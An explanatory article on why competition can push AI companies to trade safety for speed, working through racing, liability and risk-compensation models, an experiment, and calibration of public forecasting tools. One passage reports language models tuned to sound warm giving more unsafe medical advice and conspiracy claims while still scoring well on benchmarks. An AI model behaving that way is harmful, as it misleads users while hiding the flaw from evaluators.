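# Safety–performance trade-offs in commercial AI development and what they mean for public forecasting tools

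## What safety and performance mean, for AI firms and for forecasts

In commercial AI development, a safety–performance trade-off is a choice between making a system more capable (or releasing it sooner) and making it less likely to do harm. For example, a company may have trained a new model and found nothing alarming in the planned safety tests, but its engineers want another month to look for failures those tests don't cover. Meanwhile, a rival is about to release a comparable model. If the company waits, it loses a month of sales, and some of the customers who sign with the rival will not come back. If it releases now, it keeps those customers, but any failure the extra month would have caught reaches the public. The company would bear part of the resulting harm, through lawsuits or a damaged reputation, and other people would bear the rest.

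Forecast makers face a similar choice. They can put a flood model or a hospital's risk score into use earlier, or get better average performance from it, if they spend less effort on how it behaves in unusual conditions.

Safety here means a low probability and low severity of harm, together with the testing and safeguards that keep them low. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review that governments initiated at a 2023 summit, uses the term similarly. It calls a system safe if it is unlikely to cause harm, whether through misuse or malfunction, and defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity.

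Performance means whatever the developer is rewarded for: capability, speed to market, scores on benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) or accuracy averaged over many cases. It does not mean quality in general. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which researchers further trained language models to sound warm. The warm models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or offering unsafe medical advice. They still scored about as well on benchmarks as their more reliable counterparts, so a developer who checked only benchmarks would have missed the increase in errors.

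The trade-off between the two is best pictured as a frontier: for each level of safety, the highest performance that anyone can currently reach. On the frontier the trade-off binds, and more of one costs some of the other. A developer short of the frontier can have more of both by doing the same work better. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, builds this distinction into a formula. A firm that uses a language model has a cost per unit of output of

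a + b/n^β

where n is the effective number of examples in the model's safety training and β reflects how easily the model learns from them. The term a is what the firm would still pay with a perfectly trained model, set at the best balance between usefulness and caution. The term b/n^β is the price of imperfect training, and it shrinks as n grows; if β is 0.5, four times the data halves it. More safety data therefore never makes the model less useful in this set-up, because whatever usefulness the best balance gives up already sits inside a. That is an assumption of the model and not a finding, and Tsoy limits it to everyday errors such as toxic replies, leaving catastrophic risks out.

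An externality is a cost that falls on people other than the one whose decision causes it. Bengio and colleagues give the example of an AI system that lets users create intimate images of someone without consent. The victim suffers psychological and social harm that does not appear in the developer's accounts. They write that market dynamics may leave companies doing less to reduce risk than would be best for society, especially where harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. Externalities also arise between businesses. Tsoy imagines travel agencies that rent a chatbot from a model provider. If the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers. The provider can charge more for a safer model, but the extra revenue may be less than the full benefit of the added safety, so the provider may spend too little on it.

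Even a monopolist has little reason to prevent harm that it will not pay for. Competition adds a separate worry, the race to the bottom, in which each firm lowers its safety because the others do or may. Bengio and colleagues explain that a firm that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to a less cautious one. Economists have modeled this formally, for example in the two-firm game in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026).

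Safeguards can also lead people to take more risk by making each step less dangerous. This response, called risk compensation, weakens the safeguards' effect. A developer with better filters may release a more powerful model, just as a driver with better brakes may drive faster.

### Resources, behaviour and timing

People use "the trade-off" to mean three different things, so they can easily misunderstand each other when one means staffing and another means test scores.

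In one sense, safety and performance trade off because they draw on the same staff, computing power and working time. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) argues that where these inputs are largely interchangeable, a company will stop investing in responsible development once further effort would bring a higher return elsewhere. This can happen even if safety work speeds up development, as long as other work speeds it up more. In November 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced a shift of effort towards safety. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reported that the shift included moving more than 100 technical employees from work on the capability frontier to projects such as alignment (making a model act as people intend).

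Better techniques ease the trade-off, but firms must still divide their time between safety and performance. Automated testing gets more done in each hour, and some research improves both capability and safety. Cheaper computing power doesn't necessarily make AI safer. In the model in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), its effect on safety depends on whether safety or performance improves faster as computing power grows.

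In the behavioural sense of the trade-off, a safeguard changes what the model itself does in a way that lowers a score. For example, if a developer trains a model to refuse questions about dangerous pathogens, it may also refuse a student's ordinary biology homework, and so fail a question it could have answered. Researchers use "safety tax" or "alignment tax" for the capability, money or time a developer loses in making a system safer, and the size of that loss has to be measured case by case. Better techniques can reduce the trade-off more in this sense than in the others. A more precise filter blocks fewer harmless questions for the same protection, and developers can mix material that preserves useful skills into the safety training. Some loss will remain even with a better filter, because when the request itself is dangerous, refusing it reduces capability by design.

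Another factor is release timing, the month in the opening example. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the Council on Foreign Relations that just before ChatGPT appeared, his company held back the first version of Claude for roughly six months because it was unsure how safe the model was. He said the delay had "real commercial consequences". Much shorter delays can matter too. Anthropic's November 2026 announcement also put off pretraining, the first and most computing-intensive stage of training, by at least six weeks for its next model. Amodei called that delay very substantial because American companies at the frontier are "rarely more than a few months apart", as quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, a post on the forum LessWrong (StanislavKrym, 2026).

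Faster tests shorten the wait, but some evidence takes time to gather, such as how people behave after six months with a product. The commercial cost of waiting also depends on what rivals do in the meantime, which no testing method can change. That cost falls if rivals wait too, but getting them to wait is a matter for agreements and law.

### Prediction tools that the public relies on

A public-interest prediction tool is a system whose forecasts or risk scores guide public warnings, public services or decisions about people. Examples are a river forecast used to order an evacuation and a risk score used to decide which patient a nurse should see. This definition is broader than the technical sense of forecasting. *Good intentions, unintended consequences* (Rostami-Tabar, Greene and colleagues, 2025) uses the word only for estimates of a quantity's future values from its own past values.

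For a public forecasting tool, performance mostly means average accuracy and early availability, or how soon an agency can buy the product or receive the forecast. Safety includes calibration, meaning that events given a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time. The tool should also stay reliable in rare events, since those are usually the reason for having a warning system. It needs external validation, meaning tests on new data by people independent of its maker, because a predictor tuned to one set of records will do well on similar records. It also needs upkeep, because the world or the data can change in ways that make past accuracy a poor guide to future accuracy, which statisticians call distribution shift. For example, a flood model trained on a river's records from before upstream towns paved over their fields may misjudge how fast the water now rises.

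Improving a flood forecast's average accuracy usually makes it safer. The tension with safety comes from the maker's commercial incentives. A better headline accuracy figure helps sell a product, while monitoring the product costs money every year and produces nothing new to announce. External validation delays release, which raises the timing problem again.

Externalities are, if anything, harder to see with forecasts. Rostami-Tabar and colleagues interviewed 21 experts from universities and industry to classify the harms specific to forecasting, which they found had been little studied. They suggest this is partly because much forecasting happens out of public view, and partly because when a forecast's harms are spread thinly over society, no single person has enough at stake to complain. One of their examples is the collapse of the retailer Target Canada, which lost $2.1 billion and closed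 133 stores. According to a Google data scientist, flawed forecasts contributed to the collapse. The company that relied on those forecasts bore much of the loss itself, but when a public warning fails, much of the loss falls on residents who had no say in choosing the tool.

### Calibration and the Brier score

A forecaster is calibrated if events she gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. If she gives each of ten possible floods a 90% chance and seven happen, she was overconfident. A city that orders an evacuation whenever the chance of a flood passes 80% would have evacuated ten times, expecting about one false alarm but having three.

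The Brier score puts a number on this. For each forecast, take the gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), square it, and average the results. Lower is better, and zero is perfect. For the seven events that happened, the gap is 0.1 and its square 0.01. For the three that did not, the gap is 0.9 and its square 0.81. The average is

(7 × 0.01 + 3 × 0.81) / 10 = 0.25

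Had she said 70% each time, the squares would have been 0.09 and 0.49, and the average

(7 × 0.09 + 3 × 0.49) / 10 = 0.21

The difference of 0.04 is the square of her overconfidence, 0.9 minus 0.7. If she had given the same forecast for all ten events, 70% would have scored best, so the Brier score gives a forecaster a reason to state what she believes. But ten events are too few to judge her by. Even if each event had truly had a 90% chance, seven or fewer would have happened about 7% of the time.

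Calibration alone does not make a forecast useful. If it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. Another forecaster who sorts the days into two equal groups, one with a 50% chance of rain and one with 10%, is just as well calibrated and more useful. The Brier score, where lower is better, rewards both calibration and this ability to tell cases apart, so the first forecaster scores 0.21 and the second scores 0.17.

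The Brier score has a serious weakness for public warnings. If a disaster strikes on one day in a hundred, a tool that gives it a 0% chance every day misses every disaster but still earns a Brier score of 0.01, which looks excellent next to the figures above. Because the score is an average, the 99 quiet days outweigh the one disaster. A buyer who compares tools by their average scores may therefore learn almost nothing about how well they predict disasters.

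### Was safety reduced, and was competition the reason?

Each of the cases in this field raises two questions, and a yes to one does not settle the other.

Whether safety fell depends on the comparison. A shorter test period may mean less scrutiny or faster tests. Rostami-Tabar and colleagues draw on a distinction from philosophy and law that includes a comparative account of harm, in which harm depends on how people would have fared otherwise, for instance if nobody had published the forecast. A flawed warning system can be worse than a careful one and still better than none. They also raise the case of a badly designed forecast that happens to do no damage. A drunk driver who gets home safely has still put others at risk, and in the same way, a year without incident after a rushed release is only weak evidence that rushing did not matter for safety.

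If safety did fall, competition is only one possible reason. The developer may have made an honest mistake, the science may not have offered a good test, or the cause may be an externality, which can exist without a competitor. Competition can also encourage safety. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield think a company expecting to have the market to itself would probably have a weaker market incentive to develop responsibly. In Tsoy's model, competition among the businesses that use an AI system generally leads them to invest more in safety than would maximise their joint profit.

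People discuss this second question with more confidence than the evidence supports. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) counts competitive underinvestment in safety among the familiar mechanisms, but a mechanism can be familiar from theory alone. To support their statement about speed and safety, Bengio and colleagues cite mostly models of idealised races, conceptual papers and reviews. They find "limited evidence" on whether companies' voluntary safety measures work in the long term. They describe the evidence on AI risk management in general as similarly limited, partly because so few incidents are reported and monitored.

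Testimony from inside the industry provides a little evidence. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a commercial race to the bottom "very real", but he also says competition can push the other way, because companies become more interested in a responsible practice when recruits say it is why they chose Anthropic instead. He runs one of the competitors, so he is well placed to know but also has a stake in the matter. Stronger evidence would be a record of a company cutting a test short in response to a rival, or a comparison of the same company's testing with and without a rival close behind. Outsiders can seldom get either because, as Bengio and colleagues point out, developers keep much of what they know about their own systems and internal evaluations private.

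## Why a firm that values safety may still cut it

Outsiders see little of what happens inside AI companies, so much of the argument that competition reduces safety comes from economic models. In a simple invented example of their basic logic, two firms race to finish an AI system, and the first to finish wins a prize worth 100. Each firm chooses to be careful or fast without knowing the other's choice. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning. If only one is fast, it wins with probability 0.8.

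Haste makes a disaster more likely. The chance of one is 2% if both firms are careful, 10% if one is fast and 18% if both are. A disaster destroys the prize and costs each firm a further 50, whichever of them caused it. When both are careful, each firm can therefore expect

0.98 × 0.5 × 100 − 0.02 × 50 = 48

A firm that is fast against a careful rival can expect

0.90 × 0.8 × 100 − 0.10 × 50 = 67

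The other payoffs follow in the same way. The table shows what a firm can expect from each choice.

| | Rival is careful | Rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
| Firm is careful | 48 | 13 |
| Firm is fast | 67 | 32 |

A firm gains 19 by being fast, whatever its rival does. So both are fast, and each ends up with 32 instead of the 48 it would get if both were careful. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Neither firm has misjudged the risk, and both would prefer the careful outcome. A single company that owned both projects would run them carefully, because the total is 96 if both are careful, 80 if one is fast and 64 if both are. Separate firms choose to be fast because a fast firm takes most of its gain from its rival.

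Firms may still race even if they care more about disasters. Suppose the people running both firms worry about the public as well as their own profits, and so count a disaster as a loss of 200 instead of 50. The outcome is now worth 45 to each firm if both are careful and only 5 if both are fast, so they have much more to lose from racing. But each firm still does better by being fast, whatever the other does.

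### How large a loss would deter them

Being fast raises a firm's expected winnings by 23, after allowing for the chance that a disaster destroys the prize, but it also makes a disaster 8 percentage points more likely. These effects cancel out when a disaster would make each firm lose 287.5 (23 / 0.08). If the loss is larger, being careful is the better reply.

Liability law can raise a firm's loss to that level. If a disaster does great harm to the public, and courts make each firm pay 237.5 in damages on top of the 50 it loses anyway, both firms have reason to be careful. Each firm's expected payoff is then about 43, up from 32 in the race without liability. Each gains because the law also gives its rival a reason to be careful.

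Courts could achieve the same result with smaller damages if they could tell which firm had been careless. If only fast firms had to pay, 190 on top of the original 50 would be enough. But a firm can't pay more than it has, so, as Askell, Brundage and Hadfield point out, it may give too little weight to the largest disasters.

A loss also deters a firm only if the firm's own choice changes the chance of suffering it. Suppose the chance of disaster is 18% if either firm is fast. A firm with a fast rival then faces 18% whatever it does, so no loss, however large, would make it careful. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a similar result for a race to deploy advanced AI. The loss from a catastrophe appears in every player's payoff and cancels out of the decision about when to deploy, so a worse catastrophe doesn't slow anyone down.

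Two careful firms could still stay careful in this altered example, provided each would lose more than about 104 in a disaster. Each firm's best choice would then depend on what it expected the other to do.

### More rivals, more enmity, more information

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between any number of teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's system works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

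Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team with e = 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

A team that trims its safety slightly is more likely to win, but it also runs more risk in the cases where it would have won anyway. If no team knows any capability, even its own, the two effects balance at

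s = μ / (e × n)

or at full safety if the formula gives more than 1. Safety falls as rivals or enmity increase. It rises with μ, because when skill counts for a lot, cutting corners gains a team little.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when μ is 2:

| Teams | Enmity | No capability known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
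|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Development is safest when teams' capabilities are unknown. When all capabilities are public, the leading team's safety depends on its lead over the team in second place. It can take full precautions if its lead is long, but almost none if a rival is close enough to overtake it.

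Adding rivals usually raises the risk. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal. In that case only weak teams cut safety, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams in the race. At μ = 5 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to about 1.3%.

Nobody has measured μ or e for real companies, so these percentages are useful only for comparing one case with another. The model also depends on a large reward for finishing first, and Askell, Brundage and Hadfield are unsure that AI offers one. Later entrants can learn from the leader's research and face clearer regulation, and in some markets these advantages outweigh those of being first. AI development may also have no finish line, although companies in an endless race would still want to hurry if the gaps between them were small.

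Sharing the prize should make the race safer by reducing enmity. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) extend the same model with a pledge that the winner will give part of any enormous profits to good causes. Suppose the firms pledge half, and consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster, but a donation only 40% as bad. The effective enmity then falls from 1 to 0.625. With two teams, public capabilities and μ = 2, the chance of disaster falls from 42% to 28%. This works only if the winner keeps its promise, and Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a company with so much new wealth might be powerful enough to obstruct the courts.

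### Racing for something not worth having

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. They are racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that perform a wide range of mental tasks at least as well as people. In the model, when the same total resources are split among more firms, the industry as a whole puts more into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic.

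Above a critical number of competitors, firms keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. This can happen in the two-firm example too. If a disaster costs each firm 250, both are still fast, and each can expect to lose 4. If one firm quit, its fast rival would still cause a disaster one time in ten, so the quitter would lose 25 on average and have no chance of the prize. As Dziuda says in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

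This gives firms a selfish reason to ask for regulation. In the original two-firm example, a rule that forced both firms to be careful would raise each one's payoff from 32 to 48. That could explain why AI executives called for a slowdown in 2026. Critics of such proposals argue that government intervention would mainly protect the profits of companies already in the lead. The model doesn't show which motive is behind the calls, since a common rule might serve both.

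The finding about the number of firms assumes that the industry's total resources are fixed, but a new company that brings its own money and chips adds to that total. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner on average. Whether it raises or lowers the risk depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical number. With few firms, extra resources can make AGI safer because each firm can do more safety work as well as move faster. A limit on computing power could therefore increase the risk in a concentrated market.

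### When firms can respond to each other

*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, models two firms that can change speed over time and react to each other, as real companies can from month to month. At every moment, each firm picks a speed between zero (a pause) and one (racing). A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research and public preparedness, rises at a constant speed g, which is less than one. A disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits can strike at any time, but only while the more advanced firm is above the threshold.

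A firm's profits grow with its own capability at a rate α and shrink with its rival's at a smaller rate β. If both firms race instead of keeping pace with the threshold, their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β), where 1 − g is the extra capability growth from racing. A firm that slows down while its rival keeps racing gives up more, (1 − g)α, because its rival's gains still reduce its profits by as much as before.

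Fudenberg and Koh compare these two quantities with an effective hazard, a single figure for how dangerous it is to race from the threshold. If the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race and lasting restraint is impossible. If it is above (1 − g)α, pacing can sustain itself but all-out racing cannot. Between the two, either pacing or all-out racing can sustain itself, meaning that neither firm gains by changing its behaviour alone.

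With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the middle range runs from 0.5 to 1. At a hazard of 0.9, two firms level with the threshold would each get 0.40 per unit of current profit from pacing and about 0.34 from racing, so both would rather pace. But a firm that expects its rival to race does slightly better by racing too. Each firm therefore needs a reason to believe the other will hold back, but the payoffs don't have to change as they do in the original two-firm example.

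Secrecy undermines that belief. Fudenberg and Koh consider firms whose progress becomes visible only when they deploy a model. A firm can then race in private and build a lead that its rival can't close by the time it responds. The longer that delay, the bigger the lead, so in the middle range pacing may survive only if firms release models soon after developing them. An outside evaluator who tracks unreleased models could shorten the delay.

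Armstrong and colleagues find instead that information makes races more dangerous, because the teams in their model choose a safety level only once, and learning that a rival is close gives them a reason to lower it. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms keep choosing, so a firm that sees its rival speed up can respond, and the prospect of that response discourages the rival from speeding up. Fudenberg and Koh's model seems more realistic for AI companies that watch each other over several years.

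The model's weak point is the safety threshold, which rises at the same speed whatever the firms do. Firms can outrun safety research but can't cut it, so the model covers only part of the problem. It also assumes both firms know exactly where the threshold is, whereas a real company could believe it was pacing and be well above it. In the middle range, the model doesn't predict which outcome the firms will reach.

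### How much slower a common rule might be

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, by the economist Li Gan, compares racing with coordination in a model of AI takeoff, the period from when AI can automate machine learning engineering until it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three labs each decide how much of their computing power to spend on making models more capable, while the share spent on safety stays at 5%. When the labs race, the period lasts 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. Under a common rule chosen to maximise their joint payoff, the period lasts 69 months and the chance falls to 6%.

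The extra months help because safety knowledge builds up over time. A year of safety research at the usual rate cuts the danger at every later stage by almost two-thirds. Each lab accepts another month's delay only if the month reduces the hazard by enough to make up for what the lab loses. Under the common rule, the required reduction is 0.25 percentage points, which covers the cost of waiting for profits. A racing lab requires about 8.3, made up as follows:

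- 0.25 for waiting, as under the common rule.
- 0.5 because the lab counts only a third of the hazard that its own speed adds.
- 7.5 because a month's delay gives its rivals a better chance of the prize.

Labs compete for the prize, and each ignores some of the hazard it adds. These two causes reinforce each other, so how much of the gap between the labs' risk and the risk under the common rule each one explains depends on which Gan removes first. Removing the competition first lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, which closes about 91% of the gap. If each lab instead counts all the hazard it adds but still competes for the prize, the chance falls to 33%. Removing the competition after that closes the remaining 39% of the gap.

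These figures illustrate a scenario and are not estimates of real labs. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumes that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research, then adjusts the reward for arriving early until the model produces that share. If the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months, or the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%, no adjustment produces it.

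The common rule would also nearly halt capability research, cutting it to 0.06% of computing power. If the rule could delay arrival by no more than 12 months, the period would last 30 months and the chance of catastrophe would still be 47%.

The models differ on whether one company can slow the others by slowing down itself. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a credible promise to be cautious can lead rivals to slow down too. In the two-firm example, the rival stays fast and the careful firm gets 13. In Gan's main case, rivals don't respond to a small slowdown and only partly match a large one. So a company that says it would lose too much by slowing down alone may be right, depending on the size of the prize and how its rivals respond, and outsiders know little about either.

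### When customers, courts and regulators reward safety

The models above leave out much of what makes ordinary companies careful. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI when they wrote their paper, start from the standard economic view that firms have good reasons to make safe products. Customers pay more for them, failures damage a company's reputation, injured people sue and regulators impose penalties. People at these companies also care what their products do. Askell and her colleagues mostly assume that firms care only about profit, in order to examine a bad case, but they don't believe this and warn that the assumption can be self-fulfilling.

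Customers alone could reverse the result of the two-firm example. A lone fast firm wins there with probability 0.8 because buyers take whichever product comes first. If enough buyers preferred to wait for the careful firm's product, that probability would fall, and below about 0.59 being careful would become the better response. Regulation could work more directly by removing the fast option.

Drug companies also gain from getting to market early, yet they don't generally race to the bottom on safety. According to Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, the most likely reason is that regulation, liability and customers together force them to bear much of the cost of unsafe products. The companies still compete, but they can lower their standards only so far.

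This works best when buyers can judge a product's safety, or can learn about it from failures that are small and easy to trace. The people harmed also need to be customers or others who can sue, and the company needs to be able to pay them and expect to stay in business for a long time. Many everyday uses of AI fit this description fairly well. If a bank's chatbot keeps giving customers wrong information about their accounts, the bank will soon notice and can switch suppliers.

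The incentives are much weaker for rare harms, as they are for diffuse ones. A buyer who has used an AI system for a year without trouble has learned little about a failure that happens once in a thousand years of use. Regulators may not know how to measure the danger, and companies may move abroad to avoid them. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield add that if progress is very fast, a company might gain a decisive lead before buyers or courts can react. The argument from customers and courts is therefore more convincing for common harms than for the catastrophes in the models.

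### An experiment with paid participants

A model can show that cutting safety would benefit a firm under certain assumptions, but not that people would do it. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paid people recruited online to play a race game in pairs, each acting as a company, and observed their choices. In every round, players chose Safe, which moved them forward 1 step, or Unsafe, which moved them forward 1.5 steps and paid slightly more. The game lasted at least five rounds, and after the fifth, each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

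Whoever was ahead at the end won a prize worth £2, and players who tied split it. A winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the game. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a 60% maximum, a winner who had played Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance of losing everything.

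The researchers recruited 471 people, and the main regressions covered 338 of them, who made 2,888 decisions. The researchers had preregistered the hypotheses that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that a person's general appetite for risk would predict unsafe play. The results supported neither. Participants played Unsafe about 56% of the time at both levels of risk, and their choices among a set of gambles didn't predict unsafe play.

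Participants played Unsafe more often, 64% of the time, when the maximum was 10%. But Fernández Domingos and Han added that group later, and about 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% of the group with a 60% maximum. The difference between the groups was no longer statistically significant once the regressions controlled for nationality and other characteristics.

The rules of the game may help explain why even a maximum risk of 90% didn't deter people. A player could get most of the benefit of playing Unsafe at a much lower risk. Against a rival who always plays Safe, a single Unsafe move is enough to win the whole prize instead of half. In a nine-round game, that move carries a 10% chance of a setback.

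After the registered tests failed, the researchers explored the data for other patterns. The clearest was that people tended to follow their rivals. In one regression, the odds that a player would choose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just done so. Players who were behind also tended to play unsafe more often, but the evidence for this is weaker. In rounds after both players had chosen Safe, the reduction in unsafe play from being ahead was statistically significant only when the analysis controlled for each player's first move (p = 0.048, against 0.113 without that control).

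Even the finding about rivals depends on the method. The association was smaller and just missed the usual standard of significance (p = 0.057) in the type of analysis the researchers had preregistered. That analysis allows some pairs to be more prone to unsafe play than others, so some of the apparent copying may come from differences between pairs. Fernández Domingos and Han warn against reading these results as the effect of one move on the next. A new experiment that tested the patterns as preregistered hypotheses would be much better evidence.

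Such a game can show that people will take risks to win a race even when they alone bear the consequences. This is useful because the models assume that people respond to such incentives. But every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't show that competition made anyone act less safely. Showing that would require a comparison group that played the same game without a rival.

Companies differ from these players in ways that could make them more or less likely to cut safety. A company has lawyers, answers to regulators and has a reputation to protect. Its staff can argue about a decision for weeks, whereas a participant had two minutes. It also has far more than £2 at stake. The game leaves out externalities, since a setback hurt only the player.

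## What a safeguard costs, and whether cheaper safeguards make systems safer

If companies cut safety because it is expensive, research that makes safety cheaper ought to help, but how much it helps depends on what the companies do with the savings.

*Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (Trager, Bova and colleagues, 2022) begins with a hypothetical case in which researchers find an inexpensive way to make many AI systems act as people intend, and explain it to every company and government. Several years later, the systems that companies deploy are as risky as ever. Modeling Cooperation, the group that built the app with Trager, explains how this could happen.

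Each company in the model chooses a point on the frontier between safety and performance, much as an investor chooses between safe and risky shares. A company that accepts more risk can expect a more capable system, provided no disaster happens. A safety discovery moves the frontier, so that a system with the same performance is safer than before. But a company may use the discovery to build a more capable system instead, a response called risk compensation. Risk compensation usually removes only part of the benefit of seat belts and bicycle helmets, but in a competition between AI companies it could remove all of the benefit of a safety discovery.

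### How rivals use up a discovery

In an invented example, each unit of performance adds 2 percentage points to the chance of a disaster, so a firm that chooses 5 units runs a 10% risk. A discovery then halves the rate to 1 point per unit. If the firm stays at 5 units, its risk falls to 5%. If rivalry pushes it to 10 units, its risk is 10% again. If 7 units is the most anyone can build, the firm stops there and its risk is 7%.

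To see why rivalry might push it all the way to 10, suppose two such firms compete for a prize. Each firm's chance of winning is its share of their combined performance, so 6 units against 4 gives a 60% chance. The winner's system may then cause a disaster, which destroys the prize and costs each firm a further 3.5 times the prize's value. Before the discovery, neither firm gains by moving away from 5 units, and each can expect this fraction of the prize:

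0.5 × 0.90 − 3.5 × 0.10 = 0.10

If both firms stayed at 5 units after the discovery, each could expect 0.30. But a firm that moved to 6 units while its rival stayed at 5 could expect about 0.32, and it would do best at about 7.5. The rival has the same reason to move, so they stop only when both reach 10 units, where each can again expect 0.10.

The discovery leaves the risk unchanged because only relative performance decides who wins. Once the risk per unit halves, both firms can double their performance, and their chances of winning and of disaster are what they were before. If a disaster costs each firm d times the prize, both settle at a risk of

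1 / (3 + 2d)

whatever the risk per unit, as long as they don't reach a technical limit. Changing d does change the risk. If courts doubled each firm's loss from 3.5 prizes to 7, the risk would fall from 10% to about 6%.

The discovery still benefits customers, who get a system twice as capable for the same risk. It also makes limits on risk easier to meet. Before the discovery, a rule capping the risk at 5% would have cut each firm's performance from 5 units to 2.5. Afterwards, firms could meet the same rule at their original 5 units. Modeling Cooperation likewise concludes that technical research may not be enough without attention to how people deploy and govern it.

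Risk compensation can happen without competition. Modeling Cooperation points out that a single developer may take more risk when doing so has fewer drawbacks for it, especially if other people bear the harm and no regulator intervenes. Competition often makes this effect stronger.

### Careful firms have more room to speed up

Trager and colleagues' model includes a performance boundary, a level beyond which improvement is prohibitively expensive. A firm already at this boundary can't turn a safety discovery into more performance, so the discovery has to reduce its risk. Firms that care least about disasters are the most likely to be at the boundary.

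The table applies this to the two-firm example, with a limit of 7 units. It shows the risk at the original rate, after a small discovery and after a large one.

| Each firm's loss in a disaster | 2% per unit | 1.5% per unit | 1% per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the prize | 14% | 10.5% | 7% |
| A further 3.5 times the prize | 10% | 10% | 7% |
| A further 8.5 times the prize | 5% | 5% | 5% |

Firms with only the prize to lose are always at the performance limit of 7 units, so every improvement makes them safer. Firms in the middle row use the small discovery entirely to raise performance, from 5 units to about 6.7. Only the large discovery takes them to the limit and lowers their risk. The most careful firms go from 2.5 units to 5 and become no safer.

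Modeling Cooperation concludes that safety improvements may be most useful when companies are not safety-conscious. When companies are already somewhat careful, small improvements may encourage them to take more risk, and only the largest are sure to help. This conclusion is about the benefit of extra research and gives no reason to prefer reckless firms, since careful firms are at least as safe as the others in every column of the table.

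The result depends on the boundary staying fixed. Modeling Cooperation acknowledges that a safety discovery might help researchers build more capable systems, which would push the boundary outwards. Even firms at the boundary would then compensate to some extent. The invented example also assumes that the discovery cuts risk by the same proportion at every level of performance. A filter that works on today's models might fail on a much more capable one, and a firm that knew this would have less reason to speed up.

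Under some assumptions, a safety discovery can make a disaster more likely. Suppose there is no technical limit and each unit of lead adds 5 percentage points to a firm's chance of winning, however capable the two systems are. The firms again start at 5 units and a 10% risk. After the discovery, a unit of lead still adds 5 points to the chance of winning but adds only half as much risk as before, so the firms keep racing until they reach 55 units and a 55% risk. Modeling Cooperation describes a similar result as possible in the model but highly unlikely in practice, because it requires a particular rule for deciding the winner and a discovery that works at all levels of performance.

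The model does not estimate how much real AI companies compensate. To find out, outsiders would need to know how much risk a company accepted before and after it adopted a better safeguard, and companies rarely publish such figures.

### When cheaper computing power helps

Governments can also make safety work cheaper by lowering the price of the computing power it uses, but developers can spend that computing power on performance as well. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, by McKay Jensen, Nicholas Emery-Xu and Robert Trager, examines when such a subsidy makes a disaster less likely. Each firm in their model divides its computing power between performance, p, and safety, s:

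p = B × (computing power for performance)^β

s = A × (computing power for safety)^α / p^θ

Here, s is the odds that the firm avoids a disaster, so s = 9 means a nine-in-ten chance of avoiding one. A and B are constants, while α and β describe how quickly safety and performance improve with more computing power. The key quantity, θ, measures how much harder a system is to make safe as it becomes more capable.

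If a firm multiplies its spending on both safety and performance by c, its odds of avoiding a disaster change by a factor of c^(α − θβ). Suppose α and β are both 0.5, and a subsidy lets a firm with a 10% risk buy four times as much computing power for each. If θ is 0.5, the risk falls to about 7%. If θ is 1.5, it rises to about 14%, because the extra performance adds more danger than the extra safety work removes.

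Firms may also change how they divide their computing power, so Jensen and colleagues solve for the firms' choices numerically. When the firms are identical, the threshold is α/β, as in the simple calculation. A subsidy for everyone raises safety if θ is below α/β and lowers it if θ is above.

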